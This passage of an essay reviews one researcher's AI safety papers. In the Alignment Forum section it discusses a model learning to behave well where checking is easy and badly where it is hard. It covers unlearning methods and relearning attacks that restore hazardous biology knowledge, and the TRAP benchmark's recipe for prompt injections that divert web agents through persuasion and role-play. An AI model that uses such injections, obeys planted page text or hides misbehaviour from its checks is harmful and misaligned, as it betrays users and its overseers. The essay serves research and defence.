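Her analysis gives the most direct evidence that relearning succeeds because existing unlearning methods make their changes where an attacker's training will naturally undo them. She and her co-authors ranked directions in the activations by how much the forget set varies along them. The top directions encoded general vocabulary, such as "virus", "RNA" and even "the", while lower ones encoded details such as a particular virus strain. They then took the part of each weight update that lay within all the directions they analysed and measured what share of it fell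 along the top 50. In Llama-3.1-8B the share was 34% for a relearning attacker, 33% to 41% for four existing unlearning methods, and about 6% for RepSelect. In Qwen3.5-9B it was between 50% and 62% for the attacker and the existing methods, and about 4% for RepSelect.

To avoid those directions, RepSelect first trains a small add-on that brings out the unwanted behaviour, so that there is something to unlearn. With the add-on active, it sums the forgetting gradient over the whole forget set and uses singular value decomposition to split the sum into components, each with a strength λᵢ. It takes the 512 strongest and multiplies each by λ_min/λᵢ, where λ_min is the strength of the weakest of the 512. It does this once for the inputs to a layer and again for the outputs. For a component 20 times as strong as the weakest, the first pass reduces its strength from 20 to 1, level with all the others,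 and the second reduces it to 0.05, so the components that dominated the gradient end up contributing least. RepSelect then discards the add-on and changes the weights in a single step.

Sondej and colleagues tested this on three models and five datasets. Three of the datasets concern knowledge (biological hazards, cyberattacks and facts about famous people), and two concern tendencies (abuse of animals and sycophancy, or flattering the user). They stopped every method at the same level of damage to ordinary text, which makes the comparison fairer than the one in the CIR paper. After a relearning attack on separate data, they measured how far the probability of the unwanted answer remained below the original model's. This drop was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best of five rivals, with a median of 10. For biological hazards in Llama, for instance, the average probability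 per token after the attack was 16.8% in the original model, 14.8% with the best rival and 3.8% with RepSelect. The five rivals don't include TAR or Circuit Breakers, the main rivals in the earlier papers.

The smallest drops are harder to interpret. On animal abuse, RepSelect lowered the probability per token by only 13% in relative terms. The authors point out that this compounds. A 50-token answer keeps about 0.1% of its original probability (0.87⁵⁰), while a five-token answer keeps half (0.87⁵). The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to one exact wording. At roughly 0.2 per token, any particular 50-token answer already had a probability of only around 10⁻³⁵, and a model can describe cruelty in countless other ways. A thousandfold drop for one wording therefore doesn't mean that abusive answers as a whole become a thousand times rarer.

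The tendency seems to have largely returned after the attack. In Llama, RepSelect lowered the probability of abusive text from 0.156 to 0.128, and relearning raised it to 0.178, above its original level. Knowledge of biological hazards came back far less. RepSelect lowered that score from 0.160 to 0.017, and relearning raised it only to 0.033.

A separate check on biological hazards supports the better result. After the attack, the researchers had Llama write its own answers and measured what share of the correct answer's words appeared in them. The share was 28.3% without unlearning, 25.2% with the best rival method and 16.9% with RepSelect. Compressing the weights or training on harmless text recovered almost nothing. An attacker who knew the method and trained only in the weaker directions did worse than one who simply fine-tuned the model. RepSelect is therefore good evidence that careful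 unlearning can make some dangerous knowledge hard to recover, but much weaker evidence that it can do the same for tendencies.

### The argument on the Alignment Forum

Removing tendencies was nevertheless the project's main motive. In their June 2025 forum post, the main public argument Yang has signed outside a paper, Sondej and colleagues wrote that removing dangerous knowledge was useful, but that they mainly hoped to remove traits such as deceptiveness, power-seeking and cruelty before reinforcement learning begins. They reasoned that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does, so a model that never tries to cheat can't be rewarded for cheating. They acknowledged that tendencies are probably harder than facts to separate from general ability, and that some might return during training.

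The main objections came from a commenter who was evidently Fabien Roger, since one of the authors mentions "your paper with Aghyad Deeb" in reply. He asked why ordinary refusal training wouldn't be enough if the aim was only to stop the model from ever trying anything bad. The unnamed author who answered agreed that it would be enough if it were robust, but expected later changes to the model to disrupt it. Yang's search paper, released four months later, describes such a case.

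Roger's deeper objection was that if developers can recognise bad behaviour, they can simply penalise it. If they can recognise it only in easy cases, the model may learn to behave well where checking is easy and badly where it is hard. He doubted that unlearning would prevent this better than ordinary penalties. The author conceded that Roger was probably right about the risk, especially if training accidentally rewarded hidden misbehaviour at the same time. The author still hoped that removing the obvious cases first would also remove the subtle ones, but was "very unsure" of that. This is the weakest point in the case for unlearning tendencies, and *RepSelect* doesn't address it, because its tests use behaviour that is easy to recognise.

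Roger also thought "unlearning" was a misleading name for training a model to do less of something. The author largely accepted this and restated the thesis to say that both unlearning and negative rewards "need to be more selective".

Roger found the drop in accuracy on hazardous biology surprisingly small and suspected that the attacks might not have run long enough. The author also called the drop "underwhelming" and attributed it to a method that was still not selective enough and to training text that overlapped little with the test. The author promised longer attacks using different facts from those in the test, and these appeared in the CIR paper.

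They came closest to agreement on timing. Roger thought it acceptable to train against bad behaviour before, during or after reinforcement learning, but considered doing it during reinforcement learning the most sensible choice for anyone worried about eroding the model's capabilities. The forum post argues for acting before reinforcement learning. Yang's search penalty applies during training and needs harmful requests only beforehand, to find the direction it penalises.

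## What has she helped to measure?

Roger's doubt about behaviour that is hard to recognise matters beyond unlearning, because developers can only correct what they can detect. Yang has co-written three papers on testing models and on the tests themselves, each led by another Oxford researcher. Her own first paper on language models was also an evaluation, of a training technique.

### Can a model explain its own decisions?

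Yang is third of seven authors on the first of these papers, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). It studies self-generated counterfactual explanations, in which a model explains a decision by giving a changed input that would have led it to decide differently. Suppose a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease. His doctor asks what would need to be different, and the model answers that at 110 it would have predicted a low risk. The explanation is valid if the model does predict a low risk when it is given the revised details in a fresh conversation. It is minimal if no smaller change would have been enough. If the prediction already changes to low risk at 125, then 110 is valid but not minimal, and it misleads the doctor about where the threshold is.

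Minimality is hard to check in ordinary text, because nobody can try every possible edit. The researchers therefore built three small datasets that contain every combination of a few features. For income they used age and education (1,920 people), for house prices the area and the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 houses), and for heart disease age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 patients). Each model judged every case, which showed exactly where its verdict flipped. The distance between two cases a and b was

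d(a, b) = average over features k of |aₖ − bₖ| / rangeₖ.

Changing only a patient's blood pressure, by half its range, therefore gives a distance of 0.5/4 = 0.125. The excess distance of an explanation is how much further it is from the original case than the nearest case with the opposite verdict is.

The seven models included Llama 3.3, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3. The researchers first asked for any revision that would flip the verdict, then for the smallest one, and the second prompt explained how to calculate distance. These are the averages over the seven models:

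| Dataset | Request | Valid | Excess distance, if valid | Exactly minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | any change | 97% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income | smallest change | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House prices | any change | 96% | 0.36 | 0.04% |
| House prices | smallest change | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease | any change | 98% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease | smallest change | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

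A minimal explanation is valid by definition, but the two aims conflict in practice when a model can't predict where its own threshold lies. A drastic change is then the safer way to flip the verdict, because a small one often falls short. When o3 had to change a house's details to raise its own estimate above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. That answer is valid, but it reveals almost nothing about how the model values houses.

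Mayne and his co-authors looked for other causes. They ruled out unstable verdicts, at least for Llama on the income data, where 91.4% of the failed explanations also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. They also ruled out arithmetic, because the reasoning models picked the nearest of four cases at least 98% of the time. In 30 reasoning traces from the larger DeepSeek model, they found no explicit attempt to predict its own verdict. Prompting it to do so raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. They suggest that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own behaviour in another conversation.

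The study uses toy datasets with only two to four features. Excess distance covers only valid explanations, so it can't distinguish an invalid explanation that nearly works from one that is far off. The prompts also required an answer with no additional words, so models without a reasoning mode had no room to test candidates. One robustness check seems to be mislabeled. The researchers report testing other distance formulas on house prices, but their baseline figures exactly match the income results.

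Later research has narrowed the conclusion. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to make small edits to film reviews and to pairs of sentences. With each doubling in model size, the share of edits that flipped the model's verdict rose by 12 percentage points, whereas the 2025 study had found no clear link with general ability. However, the tasks differ. Swapping "terrible" for "great" can often reverse the verdict on a film review, which doesn't require knowing where the threshold lies. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured closeness to the original text, not to the smallest edit that would have worked.

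Mayne himself led a more favourable follow-up, without Yang. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation helps an observer, here another model, to predict its answers to similar questions. They defined the gain as

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

which is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes. For 18 newer models the gain was between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped slightly more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, so models do seem to have some knowledge of themselves. Yet 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. The two studies are compatible, because a model can know roughly which features matter to it without knowing the exact point at which its verdict changes.

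*From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper, makes a more general objection to such tests, arguing that a single run is weak evidence about an explanation because the same model can answer the same question differently next time. The 50 rewordings partly address this, but only for one model and one dataset.

### How easily can a web page divert an agent?

Yang's search paper dealt with users who ask for something harmful. An agent can also go wrong when the user's request is harmless, if a stranger has planted instructions in a page the agent reads. *It's a TRAP! Task-redirecting agent persuasion benchmark for web agents* covers this kind of attack, called prompt injection. Karolina Korgul led the paper, and Yang is second of its ten authors.

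The agents worked on copies of six sites (Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork), so no real user was at risk. They had 18 ordinary tasks, such as looking up an event. In each run, the researchers replaced some text that an outsider could plausibly write, such as a review or a profile, with an injection. They built the injections from five parts:

- the control that the agent should click, either a button or a link
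- its location on the page
- one of seven principles of human persuasion, such as authority or social proof (the suggestion that others have already complied)
- one of five ways of manipulating language models, such as role-play or imitation reasoning steps
- tailoring, which means mentioning the user's own task

The main test combined each of the seven principles with each of the five methods and tried all 35 combinations on each of the 18 tasks, for 630 runs per model. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked the planted control. A click does limited harm by itself, but afterwards the attacker controls what the agent reads. Counting clicks also avoids having to judge whether an agent that abandons a longer attack refused to continue or was unable to.

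| Model | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

The average was 25%. Korgul and colleagues see a link between robustness and staying on task, which fits the results for GPT-5 and Claude. But Llama may have scored low because it sometimes couldn't find its way around a site and so never reached the trap.

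Small changes to an attack greatly affected how often it succeeded. In a controlled comparison on one email task, attacks using buttons worked on Gemini 66% of the time, while those using links worked 9% of the time. On the LinkedIn copy, where the agent had to find a candidate's work authorisation, an injection succeeded 52% of the time in the profile's "About" section and 4% of the time in a random post. Tailoring the attack raised the success rate from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food delivery task. The researchers call these the two most vulnerable tasks, which is puzzling because both starting rates are far below the 25% average.

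They also report that attacks that beat GPT-5 work on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that beat DeepSeek-R1. Much of this difference arises because far fewer attacks beat GPT-5 (80) than DeepSeek-R1 (273). About 71 attacks beat both, which is 89% of those that beat GPT-5 but only 26% of those that beat DeepSeek-R1. Still, 89% is about twice the overall rate at which attacks beat DeepSeek-R1, so attacks that beat GPT-5 do tend to work widely.

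The researchers ran the full benchmark only once, though repeated runs on 120 tasks differed by less than 3%. They tested no defences, and all six models date from 2025. Newer models do much better on other tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios with the company's safeguards on. Without the safeguards, which scan incoming content and block dangerous actions, the success rate was 3.7%. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time.

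These figures don't show how Opus 5 would score on TRAP, because the tasks and attacks differ. But Anthropic's tests aren't necessarily easier. For an earlier version of its browser extension, Anthropic used an adaptive attacker that tried and combined many known techniques, whereas TRAP's templates are fixed. The 25% figure is best read as a record of how agents behaved in 2025. TRAP's method of varying one part of an attack at a time will probably stay useful for longer.

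### Do benchmarks measure what they should?

A low score on TRAP is meant to show that a model resists manipulation, but Llama's may partly reflect incompetence. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and it also applies to "reasoning" and "safety" in language models.

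*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how benchmark makers deal with it. Yang is a middle author in this large collaboration. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published from 2018 to 2024, and a keyword search left 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522, and 29 experts read these and kept 445. For each benchmark, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about the target ability, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

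Almost every paper had a weakness. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Between 27% and 39% chose some of their material because it was easy to obtain (the review's figures are inconsistent). Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, and just over half gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

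Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, with a checklist for each:

1. Define the ability, and measure its parts separately.
2. Control for other skills, such as producing a required answer format.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole range. An exam designed for use without calculators has convenient numbers, so it can't predict how a model handles awkward ones.
4. State the limits of any reused data.
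5. Check whether models saw the questions in training, and keep some questions secret.
6. Report uncertainty and use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors, to see whether models fail for the intended reason.
8. Explain why the benchmark is a valid measure.

They try the checklist on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They judge the benchmark generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but less clearly valid as a test of "logical reasoning". They think leaked questions have probably inflated scores over time.

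In the review, two reviewers coded the same paper in only 46 cases, and their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automatic screening may have dropped relevant papers, and the focus on conferences excludes benchmarks that companies publish themselves. The review also records mainly what authors did and reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. Yang's website sums up the finding as "A wide range of LLM benchmarks do not measure what they claim." This is stronger than the evidence, because the reviewers found the claims consistent with the stated definition in 435 benchmarks and inconsistent in only 18.

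Scores can help establish whether a particular benchmark is valid, which a checklist can't do. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes statistical models for finding signals shared across many benchmarks. If several tests measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together and correlate less with scores on tests of other abilities.

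### Early work on the order of training examples

*Evaluating Fine-Tuning Efficiency of Human-Inspired Learning Strategies in Medical Question Answering* (Yang, Bean and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper that Yang led, tested whether study habits that help people also help language models. The team trained four models, of 1.1 to 13 billion parameters, on 874 questions from Polish medical licensing exams. They compared random order with five alternatives: one subject at a time, alternating subjects, easy to hard, and easy to hard combined with each of the two subject arrangements. They measured difficulty by how often human candidates had answered wrongly and, separately, by how much probability six other language models gave to wrong answers. They then tested the trained models on three sets of medical questions.

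The largest gain over random order was 1.81 percentage points, on one of the three test sets. It came from alternating subjects while raising the difficulty, as rated by language models. On her site, Yang rounds this to 2% and credits it to "curriculum learning", though that term usually means easy-to-hard order. The alternating order gained 0.84 points on average across all models and test sets. Plain easy-to-hard order gained 0.42 points with the language models' ratings and 0.05 with the human ratings.

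No ordering was best for every model, and picking the best one after seeing the results overstates the gain a developer could expect from choosing an order in advance. The smallest of the four models gained the most, but it scored only 20% to 22%, about the same as guessing among five options. Because the models were trained on a single small set of exam questions, the study may also have missed benefits that need more data. In a further test with one model and 11,400 questions, easy-to-hard order scored highest on all three test sets, beating random order by an average of 0.70 points. Yang and her co-authors were cautious about their results and warned that earlier studies had generalised about curriculum learning from single models.
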